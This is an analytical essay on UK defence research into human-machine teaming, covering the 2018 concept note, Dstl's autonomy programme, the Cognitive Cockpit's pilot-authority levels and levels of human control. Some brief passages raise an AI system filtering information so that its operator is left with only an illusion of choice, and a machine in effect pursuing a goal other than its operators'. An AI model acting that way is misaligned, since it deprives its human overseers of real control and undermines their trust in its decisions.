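# Human-machine teaming in UK defence autonomy research

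## The institutions, documents and terms involved

Human-machine teaming is the British defence establishment's term for combining people, artificial intelligence (AI) and robots into one fighting system that uses the strengths of each. The founding document is the UK Ministry of Defence's *Human-Machine Teaming* (Joint Concept Note 1/18, 2018). Government scientists have worked on the idea ever since, for instance by giving helicopter pilots control of drones from the cockpit and testing a robot that looks for chemical agents while its operators stay at a safe distance. When the machine can choose its own actions within a task, researchers tend to write "human-autonomy teaming" instead.

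### Who does what

The Ministry of Defence is the government department that makes defence policy, buys equipment and directs the armed forces. The three services (the Royal Navy, the British Army and the Royal Air Force) eventually use what the research produces, and they also write their own plans. The British Army (2022), for example, set out an approach that would use robotic and autonomous systems "within Human-Machine Teams" across the force over about a decade.

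The 2018 note came from the Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre (DCDC), the ministry's in-house think tank at Shrivenham, near Swindon. The centre became Defence Futures after a reorganisation in July 2024, and then Defence Futures and Force Design, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Defence Futures* page.

The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) is the Ministry of Defence's own science organisation and carries out or commissions much of the research on teaming. According to Dstl's *From bomb‑proof pants to laser weapons*, it was formed in 2001 from the part of an older research agency that the government kept when it privatised the rest, and it now employs around 4,800 people, most of them scientists, engineers and analysts. Companies that wanted to take part in the research could apply to the Defence and Security Accelerator (DASA), which ran open competitions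 on Dstl's behalf. DASA's job was to find and fund "exploitable innovation", according to its *Defence and Security Accelerator* page.

UK Defence Innovation launched on 1 July 2025 to take over the work of DASA and other innovation units, according to DASA's *A new era for defence innovation*. The government's register gives DASA's closing date as 2 February 2026. Dstl has been part of the National Armaments Director Group since April 2025. techUK's *2025 the year in defence*, a round-up by the technology trade association, describes the group as the home of the ministry's enabling organisations. In September 2025 it was still undecided whether Dstl would survive in its present form. In a written answer that month, available in Parallel Parliament's *Defence* (2025), the minister Luke Pollard said the government had not yet settled the form of a planned new research organisation, which might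 keep the Dstl name.

### The standing of a concept note

A concept note is a proposal about the future and is not binding on the armed forces. The UK Ministry of Defence's concept writers look beyond current policy and budgets to how the forces might operate over the next 20 years. They aim to "inform and influence" policy, the design of the forces and the equipment they will need, according to the ministry's *Strategic and Joint Capability Concepts* page. The teaming note covers the period to 2035.

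Doctrine, the official account of how the forces should think about and conduct operations, has more authority. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Joint Doctrine* page describes joint doctrine publications as "fully endorsed UK national doctrine". The UK Ministry of Defence (2022) calls its top-level doctrine publication an essential part of professional military education.

Policy is what ministers have decided the forces will and will not do, and later ministers can reverse it. When DCDC wrote the teaming note, for instance, the ministry's stated position was that it did not operate lethal autonomous weapons and had no plans to develop them. Concept notes are only advice, but the law binds commanders whatever the policy is, and a commander who deliberately attacks civilians commits a war crime.

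The UK Ministry of Defence has withdrawn *Future of Command and Control* (2017), a companion to its concept note *Human-Machine Teaming (JCN 1/18)* (2018). The ministry's page for the teaming note has no withdrawal notice, and the idea is still in circulation. A 2025 ministry concept note on command and control lists a background paper on how "human-machine teamed decision-makers" make decisions.

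### Automation, autonomy and variable autonomy

An automated system follows preset rules, so anyone who knows the rules can predict what it will do. *An Introduction to Automation and Artificial Intelligence*, a primer by the Freeman Air & Space Institute at King's College London, gives the everyday example of a player piano, in which holes in a roll of paper fix every note before the music starts. A simple landmine is a military example. Its only rule is to explode when enough weight presses on it.

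An autonomous system chooses among courses of action without needing human control. The passenger in a driverless taxi supplies a destination, and the car works out the lanes, the speed and when to brake. The 2018 note gives a military equivalent, in which an operator orders a machine to go to a map square, watch a given area, report enemy units and otherwise send only a report on its own condition every three days. Nobody tells the machine how to conduct the search. An observer could predict its overall activity but perhaps not each move. The ministry's official definition is stricter, since it also requires the machine to understand "higher-level intent". Article 36's *Shifting definitions* (2018) describes how campaigners have pressed the ministry on its definition of autonomous weapons.

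Variable autonomy means raising or lowering how much a machine does on its own as the task and the risk change. A driver on an empty motorway may leave speed and lane-keeping to the car and take both back at the roadworks. The military case for it comes from the limits of human attention. In trials in 2016, Dstl and the defence company QinetiQ found that one operator could actively handle four or five uncrewed systems, provided that none of them required concentrated attention. One person can watch the video from four drones circling over areas of interest, but flying a single drone through difficult terrain while avoiding threats takes that person's full attention, leaving none for the others. The remedy in the 2018 note is to let the operator quickly hand more of the low-risk work to the machines, with alarms that call the operator back early enough to understand a problem and act on it.

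Control can also vary from one function of a machine to another. In the note's example, a watchkeeper in a ship's or headquarters' operations room can, with permission, briefly turn an aircraft's camera towards a target but cannot fly the aircraft.

The distinction between automated and autonomous is less clear in practice than in the official definitions. Phalanx, for example, is a radar-guided gun that serves as a ship's last defence against incoming missiles. Once a sailor switches it to automatic, it searches the sky, picks out objects that are closing on the ship in a threatening way, aims and fires with no further human action. It follows rules that engineers wrote in advance, so it is automated by the official definition, and the ministry calls it "very highly automated". In everyday military talk, however, people call a machine autonomous when it reacts well to its surroundings and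 needs little or no supervision while it works. Phalanx meets that standard, and so does the landmine, as the ministry concedes in an annex to the 2018 note. Lawyers and ethicists often reserve the word for something with agency of its own, which would exclude both weapons and every other current machine.

The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST), which briefs members of both Houses, reported in *Automation in Military Operations* (2022) that there is no agreed definition of autonomy. Dstl's definition ties autonomy to the use of AI. This excludes landmines, but whether a gun with target-sorting software is autonomous depends on whether that software counts as AI. A loose definition can make a law apply too widely. When Nevada first permitted driverless cars, its legislators defined an autonomous vehicle as one that substitutes AI for human decisions. Modern cars do that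 constantly, for example when they brake to avoid a crash, so the law unintentionally put heavy restrictions on ordinary vehicle sales until the state repealed it.

In the same annex, the ministry deals with this problem by treating autonomy as a matter of degree and assessing each function separately. For Phalanx, the division of functions is fairly clear. The machine searches, aims and fires, and a person decides whether to switch it on.

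### The decision cycle and the person's place in it

British military writing about AI relies heavily on the OODA loop, a model by US Air Force colonel John Boyd that describes fighting as a repeated cycle of four steps (observe, orient, decide, act). For example, a ship's radar picks up an aircraft flying low towards it (observe). The officer on watch compares the contact with airline routes, with what hostile aircraft did last week and with years of training, and judges that it might be an attack (orient). The officer chooses to issue a radio warning (decide) and issues it (act). The aircraft's reply or silence is a new observation, which starts the cycle again. A side that completes the cycle faster can leave its opponent reacting to a situation that has already changed.

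Two details of Boyd's diagram matter for machines. He labelled the decision a "hypothesis" and the action a "test", so every action partly tests whether one has understood the situation. He also drew an arrow from orientation straight to action, bypassing the decision, for responses so well practised that they need no deliberation. An automatic gun is rather like that shortcut, because people made the decision earlier, when they wrote the gun's rules and when they switched it on.

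The usual terms for human control are based on the same picture of a loop. A person is "in the loop" when the machine cannot complete the action until that person approves it. A person is "on the loop" when the machine acts by itself but the person is watching and can stop it. People are "out of the loop" when nobody can intervene. A sailor supervising Phalanx in automatic mode is on the loop, but is out of it in practice if the missile arrives before the sailor can make sense of the display.

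Labels such as "in the loop" record where a person sits in the process but give little indication of how much that person can influence the result. An operator could count as "in the loop" and still have no real choice. The Ministry of Defence raised this problem in 2018, when it warned that an AI system might filter information until only one rational choice remained, leaving the operator with the illusion of having made the decision.

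### Narrow and general AI

Narrow AI is software optimised for particular tasks, such as recognising vehicles in photographs. The 2018 note defines artificial general intelligence as a machine that can do everything a human brain can do, equally well, and can take on any new problem without modification. DCDC wrote the note, including its concept of teaming, for the era of narrow AI only, and warns in the preface that the note's assumptions and deductions "will no longer be valid" when, or if, general AI comes near.

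It is unusual to state an expiry condition so frankly, but the note gives no test for deciding that the era of narrow AI is over, and systems can become much more general without matching the human brain at everything. Dstl has meanwhile been trying to widen what its systems can do. A Dstl list of research priorities includes "going beyond 'narrow AI'", a few lines above human-machine teaming. Dstl put funding for its AI programme at about £80 million over four years.

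### Dstl's autonomy programme

Dstl's work on autonomous machines covers air, land and sea, and its stated aim is to build uncrewed platforms and autonomous systems that are effective and trustworthy. Dstl's *Robotics and autonomous systems*, a public guide published in December 2021 and updated in June 2022, assigns robots the tasks that are "dull, dirty, dangerous, or physically or cognitively hard" and leaves people those that need creativity and imagination. Soldiers looking for a safe place to cross a river have used rowing boats and string, and Dstl has worked with industry on amphibious vehicles and drones to do the job instead. In another project, a very small number of operators controlled a swarm of more than 20 drones carrying out different tasks simultaneously. During the Army Warfighting Experiment of 2020, soldiers, aircrew and scientists spent two weeks on Salisbury Plain using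 drones and robotic ground vehicles alongside their normal equipment.

The guide names human-machine teaming as one of five key capability areas. The other four are:

- design, integration and interfaces
- consent, trust and confidence
- verification, validation and vulnerabilities (whether a system behaves as intended and withstands attack)
- threat assessment

The 2018 note covered trust and assurance in its chapter on teaming, as part of what makes a team work, whereas Dstl's list separates them. Teaming also appears in Dstl's *AI and data science* guide, so it is a subject for AI specialists as much as for roboticists. The research priorities place teaming under AI, with interfaces and AI ethics as subtopics of teaming, and list robotics separately.

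In 2023 Pete Stockel of Dstl presented a framework for judging how close an autonomous system is to being usable. It sorts the factors into six groups (Stockel, 2023). "Human-Autonomy Teaming & Control" comes under integration and interoperability, beside open technical standards, while legal questions and the appetite for risk come under consent and confidence. In this engineering view, teaming is one factor among many and less prominent than in the 2018 note.

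The programme is still active. In July 2026 UK Defence Innovation opened *Novel Autonomy and Robotics (Phase 1)*, a competition for early-stage ideas, on behalf of a Dstl project called Autonomy Programme Incubator. Defence Online (2026) reported that first proposals were due on 11 August and linked the competition to the growing importance of operating "at machine speed and scale".

### From 2018 to late 2026

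The ministry published the teaming note in May 2018, and the Salisbury Plain experiment followed in 2020. In January 2022 the Army adopted the language of human-machine teams for its robotics plans, and later that year the government made "context-appropriate human involvement" its current policy test for weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Reorganisation took up much of 2024 and 2025. In the summer of 2026 the government released its long-delayed Defence Investment Plan. Drone Wars UK, which campaigns against armed drones, counts £5 billion for military drones and over £5 billion for military AI in the plan (*UK Military Drone and AI Programmes*, 2026). That November the Royal Navy brought HMS Tyne to London to promote a "Hybrid Navy" that builds autonomous technology into frontline operations (Chapman, *HMS Tyne showcases UK's 'Hybrid Navy' ambition in London visit*, 2026).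 The Navy plans to fly an autonomous combat aircraft from one of its carriers in 2027 (Chapman, *Royal Navy to fly Northrop's Talon Blue CCA from carrier in 2027*, 2026). The concept behind these plans rests on the assumptions that people judge context better than machines do and that the machine is working towards what its operators want. This leaves open whether "team" still describes the arrangement when the machine is better at the task than the person supervising it, or when it is in effect pursuing something else.

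## Human factors research before the teaming concept

British scientists studied how people and computers should share work long before the Ministry of Defence called the two a team. Most of these scientists worked in human factors, the study of what people can and cannot do and how they behave around technology. The ministry made human factors a requirement when buying equipment, and scientists at Farnborough in Hampshire used the discipline to work out how much authority a fast-jet pilot should hand over to the aircraft.

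### Designing equipment around people

Human factors integration is the practice of designing equipment around the people who crew, operate and maintain it, and around anyone it might hurt. The Ministry of Defence introduced the term in 1993. A radio, for example, can pass every electrical test and still be useless to a soldier who is cold, tired and wearing thick gloves. If the designers find this out early, they can change the switches, but after delivery the Army has to pay for a redesign, train its soldiers to work around the problem or put up with it.

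The Ministry of Defence's *JSP 912 Human Factors Integration for Defence Systems Part 2* (2024) divides the work into five domains:

- personnel: how many people the system needs, and with what physique, senses and aptitudes
- training: the knowledge and skills those people need, as individuals and as teams
- human factors engineering: the design of controls, displays and working spaces, including the analysis of which functions go to people and which to machines
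- system safety and health hazards: anything that could kill, injure or sicken people or damage the system, from a malfunction to bacteria in a ship's galley
- organisational and social: how units are structured and how their members work together

SEBoK's *Human Systems Integration*, part of an online reference work for systems engineers, gives an older British list of seven domains, which separates manpower from personnel and health hazards from system safety. The domains affect one another. For example, more automation on a ship may change the number of sailors it needs. The same rules apply to uncrewed systems, since people still have to operate, maintain and support them.

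JSP 912, a Joint Service Publication, is an internal Ministry of Defence rulebook and, unlike the 2018 teaming note, is binding. *JSP 912 Human Factors Integration for Defence Systems Part 1* (Ministry of Defence, 2021) requires staff to apply human factors integration to every acquisition, including off-the-shelf purchases, upgrades and technology demonstrators. Contracts must require companies to work to Defence Standard 00-251, the current issue of which is the ministry's *Human Factors Integration for Defence Systems* (2021). The ministry last updated both parts of JSP 912 in May 2024, according to its *Human Factors Integration in defence systems (JSP 912)* page. A timeline in slides from the International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE, 2016) dates the first JSP 912 to 2010 and the standard to 2015.

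Each project team analyses the risks that involve people early on, then adjusts the amount of work to the project and concentrates it where those risks are greatest. The ministry has the final say on what a supplier may leave out. The 2021 directive cautions staff against asking for too much, because they will get "valueless reports" instead of useful analysis. So every project has to consider its operators, but the depth of testing can vary a great deal.

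### The Cognitive Cockpit

From the late 1980s, researchers in aviation medicine worried about fast-jet pilots blacking out in hard turns or losing track of which way was up, known as spatial disorientation. Spatial disorientation accounted for about a fifth of the US Air Force's most serious accidents between 1991 and 2000 and killed 60 people. One proposed answer was a "safety net", a system that would detect an incapacitated pilot and fly the aircraft until the pilot recovered. Pilots doubted its reliability and its usefulness in combat, and the need to override them "proved hard to sell", according to *From Safety Net to Augmented Cognition* (2002) by Taylor, Brown and Dickson, who worked for Dstl, the Royal Air Force and QinetiQ.

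The Cognitive Cockpit was a three-year ministry project at Farnborough, under the agency that later split into Dstl and QinetiQ. The scientists kept the idea of monitoring the pilot, but they built an assistant whose powers the pilot agrees before take-off, rather than a computer that takes the controls when it classifies the pilot as unfit.

The assistant had three modules. The Situation Assessment Support System tracked the aircraft and its surroundings and recommended actions. The Cognition Monitor estimated the pilot's alertness, stress and workload from brain activity, heart rate, breathing, eye movements and use of the controls. The Tasking Interface Manager followed the mission plan, combined it with the output of the other modules, and controlled what the computer did for the pilot and how insistently it presented information.

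The tasking interface drew on lessons from a US Army helicopter programme. Pilots were meant to be able to give the computer a task as they would a skilled crew member, which required the pilot and the computer to work from one shared model of the mission's tasks and goals. This was human-machine teaming, though not yet called that, some 17 years before the concept note.

### Six levels of authority

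The project divided work between the pilot and the computer using a scheme called Pilot Authorisation and Control of Tasks (PACT). Its designers took the idea of a contract from air defence crews. For each task, the pilot agrees in advance what the computer may do alone, what needs the pilot's approval and which events will change the arrangement. Levels 1 to 4 are named with army terms for support, which military users would already know.

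| Level | Name | What the computer does | What the pilot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Commanded | Nothing | Performs the task |
| 1 | At Call | Gives advice only when the pilot asks | Performs the task and asks for advice if needed |
| 2 | Advisory | Gives advice unprompted | Decides whether to accept the advice, and performs the task |
| 3 | In Support | Gives advice, and acts if the pilot authorises it | Authorises the action or declines |
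| 4 | Direct Support | Announces an action and takes it unless the pilot objects | Can revoke the action |
| 5 | Automatic | Acts on its own | Can interrupt |

One of the tasks was releasing chaff, the metallised strips that an aircraft drops to confuse radar. In Taylor and colleagues' example, the pilot has set this task to level 5, so the computer releases chaff as soon as the situation calls for it. The contract allows the level to fall to 4, 2 or 0 in certain circumstances, such as when less than 30% of the chaff remains. At level 4, the pilot gets the message "About to chaff" and has a moment to cancel. At level 2, the computer recommends a release and leaves it to the pilot, and at level 0 the pilot gets no help.

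This contract excludes levels 3 and 1. At level 3 the computer would propose a release and wait for the pilot's approval, and at level 1 it would offer nothing until the pilot asked. The paper gives no reason for excluding these levels, or for reducing the computer's autonomy as the chaff runs out. Presumably each remaining release is more valuable and deserves more thought.

The most important step on this scale is from level 3 to level 4, because if the pilot is too busy to answer, the computer does not carry out a level 3 task but does carry out a level 4 one. An unconscious pilot cannot revoke anything, so for that pilot level 4 works just like level 5. The plans for pilots who have blacked out, or who know they are disoriented but cannot recover, set the controls no higher than level 4. This formally keeps the pilot in charge, but in practice it restores the safety net that pilots had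 resisted, with their agreement given in advance.

During the flight, the pilot can also change the levels by voice, touch screen or buttons on the stick and throttle, and the computer can change them under rules the pilot agreed during planning.

The paper shows how this would work in an imaginary 90-second mission segment. A lone pilot, Dell, is leaving a target when a missile radar picks up the aircraft. The assistant, nicknamed ODIN, proposes jamming (level 3), suggests a defensive turn (level 2) and releases chaff (level 5, then level 4 as the supply runs low). The chaff system then fails. When Dell looks down to restart it, the Cognition Monitor detects that he is not attending to an incoming missile, and ODIN repeats a spoken warning until he acknowledges it. ODIN also begins an automatic evasive manoeuvre, which Dell interrupts to fly his own.

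A second missile explodes close by and leaves the aircraft short of fuel. ODIN advises Dell to consider dropping the external tanks and offers two routes to another airfield. Dell picks a route but stays absorbed in the display. He does not drop the tanks or begin the climb, and the aircraft starts to lose height. ODIN tells him to check his altitude and then changes several contracts at once. It raises flares and electronic countermeasures from level 3 to level 4, and lowers evasive manoeuvres to level 2 because fuel is short. When Dell asks for the reason, the display shows "Reduced pilot capacity".

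The Cognition Monitor is least useful in the most dangerous form of disorientation, when the pilot does not know that anything is wrong. The pilot is relaxed and speaks normally, with ordinary brain activity and a low heart rate, so the warning has to come from the aircraft's data, such as an unexplained loss of height.

Squadron Leader Phil O'Dell, an RAF test pilot, repeatedly flew the original version of this scenario, which the project used for its demonstration to the ministry on 23 March 2001. The designers had made the scenario difficult enough to defeat a pilot without the assistant, but the paper reports no comparison flights without it and no scores for O'Dell's performance. The disorientation episode was added later and worked through on paper. The project showed that engineers could build such a system and that an expert could fly with it, but not whether it would make ordinary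 squadron pilots safer.

### From one cockpit to human-autonomy teams

By 2018 researchers were asking how to assess teams of people and autonomous systems, as well as a single pilot and aircraft. That year UK researchers presented REMEDE, a protocol for assessing human-autonomy teamwork, to NATO. REMEDE was also chosen as the method for Dstl's STRATUS trial.

Human Autonomy Teaming for Adaptive Systems (HATAS), which Dstl funds and leads jointly with QinetiQ, focuses on the longer term. In QinetiQ's September 2021 article *Preparing for a future of Human Autonomy*, the company's Bill Biggs uses "human-machine teaming" for the stage the armed forces were then approaching, in which operators delegate work to semi-autonomous systems and adjust how much those systems do. PACT would fit that description. He reserves "human-autonomy teaming" for a later generation of machines that adapt to situations,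 decide rapidly and anticipate. People would still be responsible for the difficult decisions about using force.

Biggs wrote while the project was still assembling its contributors, who included Diem Analytics, Montvieux and Thales, so the article contains plans but no results. Service personnel and Dstl scientists were to test ideas first in table-top exercises, then in simulations and finally in live experiments. The main danger he describes is that poor interaction between person and machine overloads or distracts the soldier or pilot, a problem that would have been familiar at Farnborough twenty years earlier.

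The more adaptive machines raise a problem for PACT-style contracts. Dell could agree terms with ODIN because somebody had listed the tasks, and the events that would change each level, before take-off. A machine that anticipates and adapts may do useful things that nobody thought to list, so the pilot will not have agreed terms for them.

### What this tradition measures and what it misses

Researchers who later studied teaming inherited measures of workload, situation awareness, usability and training. Workload is the demand a task places on a person, and the Cognition Monitor estimated it separately for sight, hearing and each hand, among other channels. Situation awareness means noticing what is going on, understanding it and anticipating what will happen next. Researchers can assess all four with real operators, and a bad score usually suggests a remedy. If pilots miss a warning, designers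 can make it louder or move it. If pilots misread a display, designers can simplify it or instructors can spend longer teaching it.

These measures work well when the machine has a known purpose and fulfils it. They take that purpose for granted, so when the person and the machine together do badly, the likely explanations are the interface and the operator's training. When Dell fails to drop his fuel tanks, for example, the assistant treats his inaction, along with signs of stress, a fixed gaze and the loss of height, as evidence that he is struggling. The inference is correct in this story because the scenario was written that way, but a competent pilot might also ignore advice because it is bad. The assistant monitors the pilot, the mission plan, and the aircraft and its surroundings, but has no comparable check on the quality of its own recommendations. The pilot can question or override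 the changes, which is a real safeguard, but it depends on the same pilot whom the system has just judged to be struggling.

Human factors practitioners can reply that the machine's own faults are a matter for safety engineers, and that human factors integration already includes safety. The Ministry of Defence's 2024 guidance covers equipment malfunction as well as operator error, and includes harm from systems that are working normally. The safety section of the ministry's older *Human Factors for Designers of Systems Part 3 Technical Guidance* gives precedence to a separate safety standard, Defence Standard 00-56. The human factors tradition therefore recognised that failures could arise outside operators and interfaces.

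With most equipment, such as a chaff dispenser that jams, an engineer can compare what it did with what it was supposed to do. This is harder with a machine that chooses its own course of action, because it could recommend a bad route with every component working. To recognise that as a fault, a safety engineer has to know what a good route would have been and what goal the software in effect served. Safety engineers therefore need to be involved when designers divide the work between machine and person. In the 2021 directive, the Ministry of Defence's chart of contributors to each domain lists safety engineers under personnel, safety and organisational questions, but not under human factors engineering, which covers that division of work.

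## What the 2018 concept note argues

The scientists at Farnborough started from a pilot who might black out. DCDC started from an arms race. In the foreword to its 2018 note, the ministry's chief scientific adviser and DCDC's director compare AI and robotics with the change from sail to steam, and warn that Britain is racing its adversaries to exploit them. The case for teaming runs through four chapters and comes down to four claims:

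1. AI and robotics will transform war, and rival states are racing to use them.
2. Machines fail abruptly at the edge of their abilities.
3. People judge context better than machines do, and will for a long time.
4. Advantage will therefore go to the side with the best human-machine teams, which may not be the side with the best algorithm.

### The evidence for each claim

The UK Ministry of Defence ranks AI and robotics with radio, aircraft, computers and nuclear weapons as technologies that could transform war. Its evidence for a race is that the United States, China and Russia had all declared strategies for gaining an advantage through them. These strategies show what the three governments believed, but all three could have been mistaken. The evidence about cost is more concrete. In March 2017 the US general David Perkins disclosed that an American ally had fired a $3 million Patriot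 missile at a quadcopter that cost $200 on Amazon. Cheap drones had clearly begun to change the economics of air defence, although a $200 quadcopter contains very little AI. By 2022 the British Army had a better example from the Nagorno-Karabakh war of 2020, in which Azerbaijan used drones, loitering munitions (which circle until they find a target) and guided weapons to defeat better-trained Armenian troops in prepared positions. That victory also owed more to drones and precision weapons than to AI.

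DCDC was unsure how long a lead in AI would last. In one chapter it says whoever gets the best systems might gain a permanent advantage, and in the next it predicts a black market in stolen AI that would shorten any lead.

Of the note's claims, the one about abrupt failure has the most evidence. DCDC cites American lessons from incidents with automated air defences and Dstl's own work on variable autonomy. It also reproduces an experiment in which alterations to a photograph, too small for a person to see, changed an image classifier's answer from "panda" (57.7% confidence) to "gibbon" (99.3%). However, this evidence concerns two different weaknesses. DCDC's warning that complex systems collapse instead of degrading gracefully is about conventionally programmed machines, and DCDC extends it to AI only in its summaries. The panda experiment did test AI, but with an image deliberately altered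 to fool it. The experiment matters for war because an enemy would try such tricks, but it does not show that AI collapses when it meets something merely unfamiliar.

Abrupt machine failure is an awkward argument for human-machine teams, because a person can help only by taking over in time. DCDC expects that a machine in difficulty may hand control to someone who has not been paying attention. It cites the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009 as a textbook case of a crew whose skills had faded and who did not understand what was happening.

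DCDC supports its claim that people judge context better than machines with reasoning and an example, but no experiment. It argues that engineers train a machine on established data, so the machine tends to fail when a problem falls well outside that data, whereas people improvise from familiar skills and usually get a workable answer. The example is a soldier storming a building who has to decide whether a figure with a gun is a combatant or a child who has picked it up. The example is good, and few people would have disputed it in 2018, but it describes the machines of the time. DCDC gives little reason to expect people to stay ahead for long. In its footnotes, it mentions a program that taught itself top-level chess in four hours, and methods that might eventually work without large sets of data.

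The conclusion that the best human-machine team wins rests mainly on a 2005 chess tournament, which two amateurs with three computers won against grandmasters who also had computers. DCDC says only that advantage will "not automatically" go to the force with the newest or most expensive algorithm, which is compatible with the best algorithm winning most of the time. Elsewhere DCDC expects forces with the best AI to have a significant advantage and thinks that small networks of high-quality AI could defeat larger forces with inferior AI, so an excellent team with mediocre software could still lose.

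Kaushal, Lynch and colleagues (2024) give a better reason to care about teams in *Leveraging Human–Machine Teaming*. They wrote this policy guide for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank, and the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American non-profit. They warn that Western forces cannot count on having better AI than China. If both sides have roughly the same algorithms, any advantage must come from how well each side uses them. They think British and American forces have an edge there, because they trust junior ranks to adapt and have experience of combining different arms. The argument assumes parity, so it does not apply to a side whose AI is a generation behind.

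DCDC never compares a team with a machine fighting alone. A team wins that comparison only if the benefit of including a person outweighs the harm from their delays and mistakes, and DCDC estimates neither the benefit nor the harm. The closest the note comes to a combat test is a simulation in which an AI running on a $35 computer dominated US fighter pilots. The AI faced people rather than a human-machine team, so the simulation does not test DCDC's claim.

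### Augment, parallel and supersede

DCDC expected the capabilities of AI and robots to grow exponentially. It concluded that nobody could confidently predict when the changes would happen, so it described three overlapping phases instead. In the "augment" phase, machines add a little to existing forces. People operate most of them by remote control, and software helps with single jobs such as recognising faces. In the "parallel" phase, machines work alongside older equipment as its equals, for example by watching an area continuously or delivering supplies. In the "supersede" phase, they become cheap and capable enough to make some existing equipment obsolete.

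The concept note uses battleships and aircraft to show how a new technology can first augment an older one, then work in parallel with it, and finally supersede it. Between the world wars, navies spent most of their money on battleships. Displacement almost tripled, the range of the main guns doubled and speed rose by half, but the ships still did the same job. Aircraft in 1914 were slow, short-ranged and lightly armed, and they augmented ships and armies mostly by scouting and spotting for their guns. Later they fought in parallel with battleships, and by 1941 carrier aircraft had superseded battleships as the dominant force in war at sea. DCDC drew on the military writer T. X. Hammes for much of this history, and used it to warn against paying large sums for small improvements to mature equipment.

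One success story, chosen with hindsight, is weak support for a forecast. The rigid airship also looked like a promising naval scout after the First World War, and an admiral in 1920 could not easily have known which invention to back.

The battleship analogy explains why the word "supersede" appears in an argument for teams. The carriers that replaced battleships had large crews and their aircraft had pilots, so one combination of people and machines replaced another. Some of DCDC's predictions follow the same pattern. For example, swarms of cheap drones and munitions might make heavy armoured vehicles useless by destroying the tankers that bring their fuel, which would not require removing people from the team.

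Another of its examples is harder to reconcile with teaming. DCDC imagines uncrewed combat aircraft that outfight crewed ones because they operate faster than humans can react, in which case the machine replaces the pilot as well as the aeroplane. DCDC also discusses which roles will be the "last" to be automated, which suggests that it expects other roles to be automated earlier. The force as a whole could remain a team of people and machines while the number of jobs for people steadily shrinks.

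Kaushal and colleagues expect a milder change, in which teaming need not displace existing equipment. They point out that tanks did not end the role of infantry, but made infantry more mobile and a smaller proportion of the army.

The British Army replaced DCDC's phases with stages of its own. In "enhanced" teams, soldiers use machines as tools. In "integrated" teams, people give machines more control and the two do complementary jobs. In "supervised" teams, machines outperform people, who supervise them so that the Army retains "meaningful human control". DCDC wanted people in the team because they would help it fight better, but in the Army's last stage they are there to keep control of machines that outperform them. DCDC's four claims do not support that arrangement, so it needs a separate justification from law, ethics or safety.

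### Mission command with machines

Mission command is a style of leadership in which a commander explains what to achieve and why, and lets subordinates decide how. People on the scene can then take an opportunity or deal with a surprise without waiting for orders. The commander has to balance their independence against the need for everyone to work towards the same goal and the risk of a bad decision.

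DCDC applies the same balance to machines. Future forces will have many machines and comparatively few people, so the people should focus where their attention matters most. A platoon commander might let drones choose their own routes over empty moorland, then take back control when a column of refugees appears. DCDC believes that this continual adjustment "will be how mission command is applied in an AI age". People remain responsible for risk because they have to judge it in context. This makes variable autonomy part of the Army's theory of command rather than just a technical setting.

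The comparison holds for how much freedom a commander gives, but not for why. A commander can give a captain freedom because the captain understands the purpose of the order and will abandon the plan if it stops serving that purpose. DCDC acknowledges elsewhere that an automated system facing an unexpected enemy move "will not possess initiative", which mission command is supposed to encourage. A machine that did understand its commander's purpose would meet much of the ministry's strict definition of an autonomous system, but it might also be too general for the note's scope.

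Variable autonomy also affects equipment. If only one operator can control a drone, it is useful only when that operator is in the right place. DCDC would prefer a shared pool of machines. Whoever understands the situation best could take over the most suitable one and release any they no longer need, within preset limits on what each person may do. Somebody would have to keep track of the machines on loan, and the controls would have to be simple enough for many different people to use. The machines would also need common technical standards, so that a unit could add a new type without rebuilding its control systems or retraining everyone.

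### How many machines one person can control

DCDC begins its figures for span of control with working memory. People can hold about seven items in it, but only two or three when they are working with changing information. Army doctrine limits a commander to five subordinate groupings, which is similar to the limit of four or five machines in the 2016 trials by Dstl and QinetiQ.

DCDC then says that one person can effectively control far more drones, 80 or more, when the swarm appears to the operator as a single entity. It attributes this figure to a 2004 paper by Lewis and colleagues.

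| What the operator deals with | How many |
|---|---|
| Separate systems, none needing concentrated attention | 4 or 5 |
| One system in a demanding task, such as flying through complex terrain among threats | 1 |
| A swarm that appears as a single entity | 80 or more drones |

The figures are compatible because they measure different things. In the 2016 trials, the operator had to deal with each system separately. An operator with a swarm can give a single instruction, such as to search a valley, and let the software divide the area among the drones, so the operator is still attending to one thing. But the operator no longer sees what each drone is doing. If six of the 80 start behaving strangely, the operator has to notice, pick them out and deal with them individually, and the limit of four or five applies again. Although 80 is a guide to how many machines one person can direct, it is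 therefore a poor guide to how many they can supervise.

Dstl has since reported a more modest arrangement, which it described as a British first. One operator controlled three uncrewed air and land vehicles from a crewed command vehicle, while the machines detected and classified threats.

### The restriction to narrow AI

The fifth paragraph of the preface limits the whole argument to the era of narrow AI. This limit matters most for the claims about abrupt failure and context, because they describe what machines could not do in 2018. Without those claims, DCDC has shown that AI is important and that rivals want it, but not that a force needs people in its teams to win.

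DCDC's wording allows two answers to whether the general-purpose models of 2026 meet the condition. The case that they do begins with a footnote to the preface, where DCDC explains that people have to modify narrow AI before it can take on other tasks. A single model in 2026 can write software, prove theorems, interpret photographs and draft a plan, and a user switches it between jobs by typing a different instruction, so it is not narrow AI by DCDC's description. The condition also takes effect when general AI comes near, so nobody has to show that it has arrived.

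The case against relies on DCDC's demanding definition of general AI, which current models do not meet. These models still make mistakes that a careful person would not, and no robot can do everything a soldier does in a building full of rubble. Many military machines also run much narrower software than the best models, partly because small drones have little room for computing hardware or batteries.

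The first answer is more convincing for headquarters work, and the second for robots in close combat. DCDC wrote the condition to cover a whole era, but its annex recommends assessing autonomy one function at a time, and that method would work for the condition too. DCDC's assumption that the human has the better grasp of context is still reasonable for a soldier clearing a house, but it needs new evidence in a planning cell, where the available tools no longer have the limits of narrow AI.

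The note's conclusions may be true even where the condition has taken effect. Cheap drones would still threaten expensive platforms, for example, and somebody would still have to be accountable for a decision to attack. But the ministry could no longer cite the note as its reason for thinking that people improve a team's performance. It would have to test people, current models and combinations of the two on the relevant tasks.

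### How the idea became an Army programme

The Army used the term in the title of its 2022 plan, *Generating Human-Machine Teams*. The plan's glossary cites the 2018 note for its definition of "human-machine team", but the entry is a slightly altered copy of DCDC's sentence about the note's purpose. It therefore defines a team as something that "articulates the challenges and opportunities" of AI and robotics. DCDC had not included the term in its own glossary, so the Army had no official entry to copy.

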